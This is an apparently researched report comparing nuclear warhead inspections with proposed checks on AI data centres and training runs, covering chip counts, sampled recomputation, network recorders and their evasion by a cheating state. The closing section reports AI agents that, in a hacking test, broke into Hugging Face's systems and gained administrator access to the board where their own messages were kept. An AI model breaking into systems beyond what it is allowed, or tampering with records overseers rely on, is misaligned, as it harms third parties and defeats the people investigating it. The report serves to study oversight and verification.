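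Adding cheating to full-scale exercises would be a slow way to measure how well inspectors detect it. Suppose planners ran 20 inspections, secretly told the hosts to cheat in ten, and the inspectors caught eight. The detection rate could plausibly lie between about 44 and 97 per cent. At the partners' pace of three exercises in two years, even this rough estimate would take more than a decade. Smaller tests of one check at a time would be more practical. A team could try to swap a glitter-covered seal or carry a shielded source past a monitor dozens of times in a week, and the partners had said in 2011 that they would hold "focussed exercises" where needed. Such tests would replace some of the invented percentages with measured ones, though they would not show how the checks work together.

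## What a managed visit to an AI data centre could confirm

After the June 2009 visit, the inspectors could say where an object had been but not what it was. Inspectors at an AI data centre, by contrast, could look directly at the chips and identify them, because the chips are commercial products rather than weapon parts, but they would not be able to tell by looking what the chips were computing.

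### Chips, racks and training runs

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Technicians mount several chips in a server, stack the servers in a cabinet called a rack, and join the racks with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools this equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, but think only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips.

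In a training run, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change the model's weights to improve its answers, make the changes and go on to the next batch. A large run uses thousands of chips for months. Developers can then use the same chips for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

An agreement could limit the total number of calculations in a training run. Counting a site's chips puts a ceiling on that number:

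calculations ≤ number of chips × top speed of each chip × time.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ a second. A site with 10,000 chips would need at least 116 days to reach the limit, and a site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years. Inspectors who had confirmed the number of chips could therefore set the smaller site aside without learning anything about its work. Scher and Thiergart propose excluding sites in this way, but warn that several small sites could share one training run over a network. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would reach the limit in the same 116 days if the slower links between them caused no delay.

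### What inspectors would check and what hosts would protect

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security website War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break down what the inspectors would need to establish:

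- The declared jobs took place as described.
- Those jobs followed the rules.
- No other large jobs ran on the declared chips.
- The host has no large group of chips hidden elsewhere.

A visit can confirm how many chips a declared site has, but establishing what jobs those chips ran would also require checks on the computation.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors compare each chip's identification number with the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only approved models, and look for tampering. The inspectors would also read activity logs and training records. The logs are weaker evidence than the identification numbers, because inspectors can check a number against the chip itself, but the host keeps the logs. Wasil and colleagues list doctoring the logs as one way to cheat.

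Most of the host's valuable secrets are files. Baker and colleagues name the weights, algorithms, and training and user data, none of which a visitor could see by walking past a rack. Daley worries more about what inspectors could work out from apparently harmless facts. The number of chips, how they are connected and how heavily the host uses them could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military or intelligence work. This is the aggregation problem that made the British hosts cautious about dimensions and background radiation in 2010. Like those hosts, a data-centre operator would want to keep its floor plans and security arrangements from anyone planning a theft or an attack.

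Hosts have more legal freedom to disclose information about AI models than about warheads. No treaty like the NPT covers AI models, so a government could choose to accept some disclosure for the sake of an agreement. Contracts with customers, privacy law and export controls could still limit what a company may show.

### Which warhead procedures would work

| Part of the inspection | Does it transfer? | Why |
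|---|---|---|
| Declared item | Yes for chips; fails for a training run | Inspectors can identify and count chips. A training run is an activity, and anyone with access can copy the weights it produces |
| Boundary | With changes | Guards can stop chips at a door, but weights can leave through a network cable |
| Shroud | With changes | A host can cover screens and customers' names at little cost to the inspection. Covering racks hides what inspectors came to count |
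| Escort | Yes | Escorts can accompany inspectors as they did in Norway, but must also keep them away from ports and cables |
| Seal | With changes | A seal can show that nobody opened a server, but staff have to open servers for repairs, and a seal does not limit what the chips compute |
| Sweep | With changes for chips; fails for weights | Chips have no radioactive signature, so inspectors must open cabinets. A copy of the weights could be on any storage drive, inside or outside the building |
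| Inspector station | With changes | Secret data may have to enter the station, so the host must control what leaves it |

A declared chip is easier to identify than a warhead because inspectors can compare it with one bought from the manufacturer and, if the host agrees, take it apart. This removes much of the initialisation problem for hardware, although a host with a state's resources could still alter a chip in a way that is hard to detect.

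Monitoring the site boundary changes most when inspections move from nuclear sites to data centres. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every lorry that left. Inspectors could catch a lorry full of chips in the same way. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which would fit on one drive or could be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second cable in under half an hour.

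Copying also defeats portal perimeter control, which relies on a pit being in only one place. Finding a model's weights where the host said they would be does not rule out a second copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor the network traffic as well as the doors. An honest host would also want this, since it fears that someone will steal the weights.

Covers would cause less trouble than they did over the dismantlement tools if the host used them only for screens, labels and cabling it considered sensitive. A host that covered whole racks because they did military work would recreate that problem, because inspectors could not tell how many chips were underneath. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would make the declared site easier to open to inspectors,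 but if the agreement exempted military sites, a host could cheat by doing forbidden work there.

The inspector station, which Baker and colleagues describe as a secured computer room, would work almost in reverse, because it would receive the host's sensitive data for analysis. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while people the host trusted would control an "outer room" around them, block wireless signals and check anyone leaving. Both sides would have to trust the small amount of information coming out, much as they did with the information barrier.

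### A hypothetical visit

The following hypothetical visit combines proposals by Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues with lessons from the warhead exercises. In it, the host has declared one site with 1,000 racks.

1. Before the visit, the host gives the inspectors a register of the site's chips, with their identification numbers and rack positions. The two sides also agree on floor plans and on what "the facility" means.
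2. The inspectors arrive at short notice. The hosts check their identities, take their phones and assign escorts. Staff stop moving equipment, and both teams watch the exits.
3. The inspectors draw 100 rack numbers at random in front of the hosts.
4. Host staff open those racks one at a time. The inspectors compare the chips with the register and look for signs of tampering.
5. The teams check the seals and camera recordings left from the previous visit, and replace any seals that staff have broken for repairs.
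6. The inspectors walk around the building to look for rooms missing from the plans. They also compare the power supply with what the declared equipment should need.
7. In their station, the inspectors list any mismatches, ask the hosts to explain them, and write a report.

At the end of the visit, the inspectors could report that the chips they examined matched the register on that day, and state how likely they were to have found a discrepancy of a given size. They could also say whether the cameras and seals showed any equipment leaving since the last visit. The hosts would not have to show them any weights, code or customer data.

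Some of this would need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible checks, classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding level of AI auditing is not yet feasible. That level would add destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring that could expose active deception. These are experts' estimates, and the warhead exercises showed that ordinary details, such as escort numbers or a faulty laptop, can disrupt a feasible plan.

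Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI systems may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspection team that compares serial numbers would mostly need technicians. The pay gap would matter more if inspectors had to judge code or the purpose of a training run.

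### Opening 100 racks out of 1,000

In this invented example, 20 of the site's 1,000 racks are misdeclared. They might hold more chips than the register shows, or faster ones. The inspectors open 100 racks at random and recognise any misdeclared rack they open.

They miss the deception only if all 20 misdeclared racks are among the 900 that stay closed. The chance that one particular misdeclared rack stays closed is 900 in 1,000. If it does, the chance for another is 899 in 999, and so on:

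chance of missing all 20 = 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 0.12.

The inspectors therefore find at least one about 88 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how many racks the host has misdeclared:

| Misdeclared racks | Chance of finding at least one, opening 100 | Chance of finding at least one, opening 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

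Sampling is likely to catch a large deception but can easily miss a small one. This weakness matters less for data centres than it did for warheads, because one missing pit could make a bomb, while one rack could not carry out a large training run. If each rack held 64 chips, the 20 misdeclared racks would hold 1,280. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a cheating host would probably need more racks or several sites.

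The inspectors would also need enough time. If opening and checking a rack took 15 minutes, 100 racks would take 25 hours, or about two days for two teams. In the 75 minutes that the British hosts allowed in 2010, one team could check five racks and would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one of the 20.

The 88 per cent figure assumes that the host cannot predict the sample or move chips once it knows the sample, and that the inspectors recognise every misdeclared rack they check. If they recognised a misdeclared rack only half the time, their chance of catching the host would fall to about 64 per cent. If they recognised one only 4 per cent of the time, the detection rate for doctored laboratory work in the American test of 1967, their chance would be about 8 per cent.

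The chance of detection also depends on which site inspectors visit. If the host has ten sites of this size and has put all 20 misdeclared racks in one of them, inspectors who visit one site at random would catch the host only about 9 per cent of the time. To do better, they would need to visit more sites or have other evidence about where to look.

### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

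Even opening all 1,000 racks would not reveal a forbidden job running on correctly declared chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A warhead inspector who finds plutonium outside the declared container has evidence of a violation, but declared chips in use may be running a permitted job.

One way around this is to limit what the equipment can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones outside it. Chips in different groups can share a training run only by exchanging large amounts of data about how to change the weights, while answering written questions requires much less data. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code.

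Some invented figures show the difference. If a model has 100 billion weights and the chips send two bytes for each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 2.3 days, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. A group of chips producing 10,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, would need only 0.06 megabytes a second.

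A developer could try to get around the limit by compressing the data or exchanging it less often. Scher and Thiergart accept that changes in training methods could make the limits ineffective. The limits might also block permitted work that involves images or video. A patient host could still send out one complete copy of that model's weights in 2.3 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes limits of this kind in its draft treaty, as one way to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. A single visit could confirm the cabling only for that day, because staff could reconnect the groups after the inspectors left. The paper therefore cites precedents for permanent supervision of private businesses, such as the US rule that meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

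Past treaties offer some support for continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty party to another. These figures show what negotiators chose, but not whether it worked. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main check, supplemented by visits to investigate anomalies, visits at a government's request, or routine visits to the most important sites.

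### Sites nobody has declared

Like Luvania's inspectors, data-centre inspectors would learn nothing about what the host had not declared. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's earlier nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

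Hidden chips could be harder to find than hidden nuclear work. Scher and Thiergart say the chips are difficult to tell from other computers at a distance. Satellites with infrared cameras might detect the heat from a large data centre, but Wasil and colleagues note that a host could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret sites might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rather track the chips themselves.

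Registering chips at the factory would start the chain of custody much earlier, as several inspectors had wanted in Norway. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and follow them to a declared data centre. Older chips would be harder to track. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central register of existing AI chips. If a government tried to register two million existing chips and missed 1 per cent, 20,000 would be unaccounted for, which is enough for a large training run.

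### Whether nuclear arms control is a fair guide

In 2023 Baker argued that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. Strong inspection systems had also grown out of weaker ones. For instance, the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones.

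Much of this argument depends on the preparations. Baker assumed that developers would find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, partly through mechanisms built into the chips. Two years later, Baker and colleagues judged that the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expected a determined state to get around the technical checks until research made substantial progress.

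Harack and colleagues at Oxford reached a similar conclusion. They rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, even if developers learn to spread training efficiently across many small sites. Governments would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides could trust. The agreement between these reports is weaker support because they share contributors. Miles Brundage contributed to both 2025 reports, and Scher helped write the Oxford one.

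Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more doubtful. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can validate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. They add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats are negotiating.

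Much of this disagreement comes from asking about different things. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can validate a count of them as objectively as a count of missiles. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is right about what a model might do, and it also applies to the job a chip is running. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a host might disguise training as inference if it accepts running around 20 per cent slower. Physical signatures have limits in the nuclear case too, because they leave the initialisation problem unsolved.

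Daley accepts arms control as a source of methods but doubts that it offers the same reasons for restraint. His main objection is that disclosure can expose the host's secrets. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves inspectors uncertain. Politicians then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. Better analysis can make this worse, because a tool that finds more evidence of cheating in a set of records can also find more secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

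To slow this cycle, Daley wants the host to be able to verify what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. The information barrier gave Torland this kind of control over one measurement. Checking serial numbers in randomly chosen racks should also be fairly easy to limit, because the check only needs to produce a list of matches and mismatches. Inspectors would learn far more about compliance from a continuous record of how a data centre uses its chips, but removing the secrets from it would be much harder. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do so reliably against another state.

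How much access a host will grant may depend more on politics than on the danger. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The US–Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which also deals with a weapon of mass destruction, scored 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they describe what the treaties provide for, not how well they worked. The researchers attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since each superpower had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from the other. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to justify than reporting requirements.

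Symmetry would be difficult to achieve if one country were clearly ahead in AI. The country that was behind might welcome inspections because they could warn it of what its rival was doing. Daley points out that the leading country would have little reason to let inspectors in if it expected to make its advantage last.

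## Checking a training run without seeing the model

The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors would have to check the computation itself. But the host wants to keep its code and data secret. The inspection therefore needs something like the UK–Norway information barrier, which showed only a green or red light.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for checking a training run without seeing the model, and many later designs share its main parts. The host keeps a record of the training run and commits to it, so that inspectors would notice any later change. A protected machine then repeats parts of the computation, checks the record against agreed rules and releases only a pass or fail.

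### Committing to a record

The record contains the run's settings, the data in the order the chips used it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Anyone with a checkpoint and the data batches that followed it can repeat that stretch of training, called a segment, and check whether it produces the next checkpoint.

The host gives the inspectors only a hash of each item, the kind of short code that the Jülich teams used to detect altered photographs. The inspectors cannot work out the weights from it. A check could work as follows, combining Shavit's proposal with the design in *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs:

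1. Before training, the host commits to the settings and data. It does not yet know what weights the run will produce, so it cannot invent a record to fit them.
2. During training, the host saves the weights at the start and end of each segment and commits to those as well.
3. A random draw selects the segments to check.
4. The host loads the selected checkpoints and data into the protected machine, which confirms that they match the hashes.
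5. The machine repeats each segment and measures how far its result is from the recorded one.
6. The machine tests the record against the agreed rules and releases a pass or fail.

The sample has to be drawn after the host commits, because a host that knew the sample in advance could report those segments truthfully and falsify others. SciCheck uses random numbers that do not exist until the host has committed, such as a code from the next block of a blockchain.

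Storage is a practical problem, since Shavit expects each checkpoint may take up terabytes. A run with 10,000 segments and two-terabyte checkpoints would require the host to keep about 20,000 terabytes. SciCheck reduces this by drawing segments to check after each full pass through the training data and letting the host delete the rest. But inspectors cannot go back to the deleted segments if they become suspicious later.

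### Recomputing 300 segments out of 10,000

Suppose a host divides its run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them, perhaps by training on forbidden data and recording permitted data instead. The protected machine recomputes 300 segments chosen at random and recognises any false one. Each segment has a 99 per cent chance of being honest, so

chance of missing every false segment ≈ 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

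The check therefore catches at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. The result again depends on how much the host has falsified:

| False segments out of 10,000 | 100 recomputed | 300 recomputed | 1,000 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Recomputing 300 segments takes about 3 per cent of the computing used for the original run. A run ten times as long, divided into segments of the same size, would still need only about 300 checks to detect falsification of 1 per cent of them, so the share of computing needed for checking falls as runs grow.

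Whether 1 per cent is a good target depends on what the agreement restricts. If it limits the total amount of training, falsifying 1 per cent of a run gains the host very little. But if it bans certain kinds of data, the host might need only a few segments to train on that data, and this check would probably miss them.

The 95 per cent figure also holds only if the host could not predict the draw, repeating an honest segment gives the recorded result, and the record includes all the training. The last two conditions are the hardest to meet.

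### When the arithmetic does not repeat exactly

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips working in parallel do not always keep the same order, and Shavit notes that even two runs of the same training steps would gradually diverge. The protected machine must therefore accept a result that is close enough. SciCheck compares the difference with how much the weights changed during the segment. *OVIG* (2026), a design for customers who pay someone else to train a model, uses an error limit based on experiments.

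If the tolerance is too tight, honest runs will fail. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per honest segment, the host would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 300 checks. If the tolerance is too loose, false segments will pass. A machine that detected only half of them would catch the host in the example 78 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

A dishonest host could also design a false record to fall within the tolerance. Repeating sampled segments comes from "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing who had trained a model, and Shavit reports that other researchers soon found ways to fool it. A state would be a harder opponent than the thieves that method was meant to stop, because it would know the true record and might spend more on the deception than on the training. Shavit left finding a secure method as an open problem. Two years later, Baker and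 colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as one of the main research challenges.

Exact repetition would remove the need for a tolerance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that inference can already give identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. This is encouraging, but a training run across thousands of chips has more places where the order of operations can change.

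### Where the recomputation happens

Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The host would load its secret files there, and only the result would come out. But it would be difficult to find chips that both governments trust.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers this close to impossible for rival states. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Someone in a chip factory can sabotage a processor by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits that an inspector could find.

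Cankaya therefore proposes that each side bring its own machine to a sealed room in the host's building. The host gives both machines the same files, and both repeat the computation. A result leaves the room only if the two machines agree, and if they differ, an investigation begins. The inspectors' machine sends its result through an optical splitter, a glass component that copies a light signal, so the host can see exactly what goes out. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope, which would not be useful with a modern processor.

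This avoids the need for a shared chip, but the host has to load parts of its model and data into a computer built by a rival. The host's protection depends on the room, the cables and the guards. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts could find its mistakes.

### Recording the network traffic

Recomputation checks a record that the host has written, but a network recording device would give inspectors some evidence that the host could not choose. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing one on every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the host to load the matching traffic into a protected machine, which checks whether the declared work explains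 it. If the host had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The device would also have to stop the host from hiding messages in permitted traffic. It would replace unused parts of each data packet with fixed values or jointly generated random numbers, and send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried no information. Some leakage would remain, because small variations in a model's answers can carry information. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate worst-case leakage at about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

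Nobody had built the device when its designers published their design. They expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Even a perfect device at the boundary would be more useful for checking inference than training. A cluster that answers customers' requests sends out traffic constantly, but a training run can go on for months inside the building and send out very little until it finishes. To observe training, inspectors would need devices on the cables between the chips. These cables carry far more data than the boundary connections, and any delay there slows the whole run. Baker and colleagues list both designing such devices and analyzing their recordings as unsolved problems.

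### Security features built into chips

Shavit proposed having the chips produce evidence. At random moments, software built into a chip would pause the chip's work, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the host for a record of the training that produced those weights. The host could not easily substitute a record of another run, because the training it described would have to produce the weights that were on the chip when the copy was made.

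This would require a large inspectorate, though not an unprecedented one. Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run within 30 days. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

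The weakness is that the host owns the chips and can tamper with them in private. Shavit accepts that a government with enough resources could defeat a chip's security features, but thinks most attacks would leave physical damage that an inspector could find. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to show most clearly what a chip has done, but the inspecting government might distrust the supplier, and the host might have to replace chips whose security was too weak.

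Another option is to put a separate security processor beside each existing chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version that encrypts the chip's data and erases its own secrets if someone breaks into it, permanently blowing fuses when necessary. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

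### What researchers have built

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete prototype. At every training step, the program adds fingerprints of the weights and data to a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before. It then repeats about 1 per cent of the steps to check that they follow the declared procedure. In tests, it detected almost all attempts to add, remove or swap enough training data to corrupt a model's behaviour. But the tests spread the changes evenly over the run. By the same arithmetic as before, repeating 1 per cent of steps would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that altered 300 steps, but only a 1 per cent chance if it altered a single step.

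The largest test model had about two billion weights and trained on two chips. The checks made training take up to 19 per cent longer. Shavit had warned that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent, so even this fast system may add too much overhead for commercial use.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust each other's results, and it runs on the trainer's own computers. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate the small scrambled program that signs the log. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing for a place on a leaderboard, but a government agency with full control of the machine would have far more skill and time to break the program.

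A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the scrambled program and the sealed room. It shows mathematically that the host did a computation correctly, and others can check the proof without seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. Another kind of proof takes less computation but shows only that the finished model achieves a claimed result on examples chosen by an auditor.

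Speed is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be 100,000 times larger. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that the method can work for the most advanced models, but they acknowledge that current rules based on training computation still depend on developers' own reports.

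Estimates of how soon governments could use any of this vary widely. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, guesses that simpler restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, might take about a year to introduce. Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods needed years of research. Cankaya's design goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months.

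Baker and colleagues recommend six independent layers of checks so that an agreement does not depend on one technology. Three are technical: features inside chips, recording devices on networks, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready, although nobody knows how well those layers would work against a state that kept its staff loyal or frightened.

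### How this compares with the plutonium instrument

The UK–Norway barrier compared a ratio of plutonium isotopes with a threshold. Physicists know why that ratio matters in a weapon, and it means the same in every country. For a training run, Shavit suggests checking the total computation, the kinds of data, the training methods or the model's scores on agreed tests. Governments would have to decide which of these indicate danger, and their choice could become outdated as methods improve. Baker and colleagues treat making that choice as a separate problem, which verification cannot solve.

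Inspectors could also change the questions after the host had agreed to the machine. Cankaya wants them to be able to run new software on old records, since a cheating host would struggle to prepare for a test that hadn't been written yet. But the host would then have to check every new program for leaks, whereas Torland had only one fixed question to certify.

British and Norwegian scientists designed their barrier together, and expected the host to build several units and the inspectors to choose among them at random. That works for a small device with readable software. Taking apart a few AI processors would give inspectors much less assurance, so Cankaya would let each side build its own machine. The drawback is that both machines have to handle the host's secrets.

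Repeated answers leak information in both cases. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit. Cankaya expects an automated system to check millions of pieces of work a day. At one million bits a day, leaking a two-terabyte model would take about 44,000 years, so a host need not worry about losing its weights this way. A short secret could leak much sooner, because inspectors who were free to choose the questions could identify one setting out of a million with 20 yes-or-no answers. Deliberate machine faults could also leak a bit each time, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults.

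If a check failed, AI inspectors would have an advantage over inspectors using the UK–Norway information barrier, which deleted its readings. A host that keeps its training record can run the same segment again on other machines, which should help distinguish a hardware fault from a false record. The two governments would still have to agree on how much more the host must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

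### Whether the record describes the real run

Inspectors can recompute a recorded segment to check that it leads from one checkpoint to the next, but this alone does not establish that the record belongs to the model the host actually uses. This is the initialisation problem again, because a host could carry out a permitted run, record it honestly and present that record in place of the one the inspectors care about.

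Inspectors could tie the record to the real model at several points. Shavit would require the host to generate the starting weights from an agreed formula, so that it could not divide a long run into shorter ones and present each as a new model. Snapshots from randomly chosen chips would link the middle of the record to the hardware. At the end, a protected machine could compare the final checkpoint with the weights the host's chips use to answer customers. These links should be stronger than the paperwork that came with the Odin bomb, because the protected machine can examine the whole model without revealing it.

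None of this would expose a second run that the host had left out of its records. To look for one, inspectors can add up the computing that the verified records account for and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁶ calculations. Over 100 days, the site has ten million chip-days available. If the records account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 500,000 could provide about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is under the limit. If the records account for only 85 per cent, the remainder could provide about 1.3 × 10²⁶, enough for a run that exceeds the limit.

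The sum is accurate only if the inspectors can accurately estimate how long each declared job should have taken. Chips often sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish, and a host could overstate these delays to hide other work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with the site's power use, but they list accurate estimates of efficiency and power among the unsolved problems.

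*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that inference divides naturally into separate compartments but that the most advanced training cannot be divided this way. If that is right, inspectors could rule out such training by confirming that a site's work stays in separate compartments, without accounting for every calculation.

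The guarantee would cover only the chips that the host had agreed to have monitored, which would leave a gap. Shavit expected that governments would have to exempt some chips, because the same processors also run climate models and other scientific work, and nobody had a simple way to tell these jobs from training.

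## Outsiders inside AI companies, and proposals for trial inspections

By late 2026 several AI companies had let outside evaluators examine their models and records. The companies chose the evaluators, who mainly wanted to know how the models behaved, not whether a state was keeping an agreement. The evaluators still had to negotiate the same things as the British and Norwegian teams: what they could see, whose instruments they used, what notes they could take away, and who cleared the report.

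### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running the agents in a test of hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, then examined the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which it did so.

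Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it reported that agents continued to compromise its systems after that. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. Luvania's inspectors had been similarly limited to checking the bomb that Torland had declared.

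OpenAI had planned a single visit. It invited the investigators back twice, mostly because they kept asking whether they had all the relevant records.

| Visit | Agents' records supplied | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | A little over 90% |

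METR found the gap by comparing the agents' records with a copy, supplied by OpenAI, of the shared board where the agents left each other messages. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent's record for only three of those. On the third visit, they repeated the test with the larger set. They found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and believed they had the agents' records for six more.

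Warhead inspectors had no test this good for Torland's documents. The test works well against a host that has been careless or has handed over a favourable selection of records. It would be weaker against a host that edited both sets of records to match, since both came from OpenAI. The evidence was also at risk before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, because by the company's own account agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

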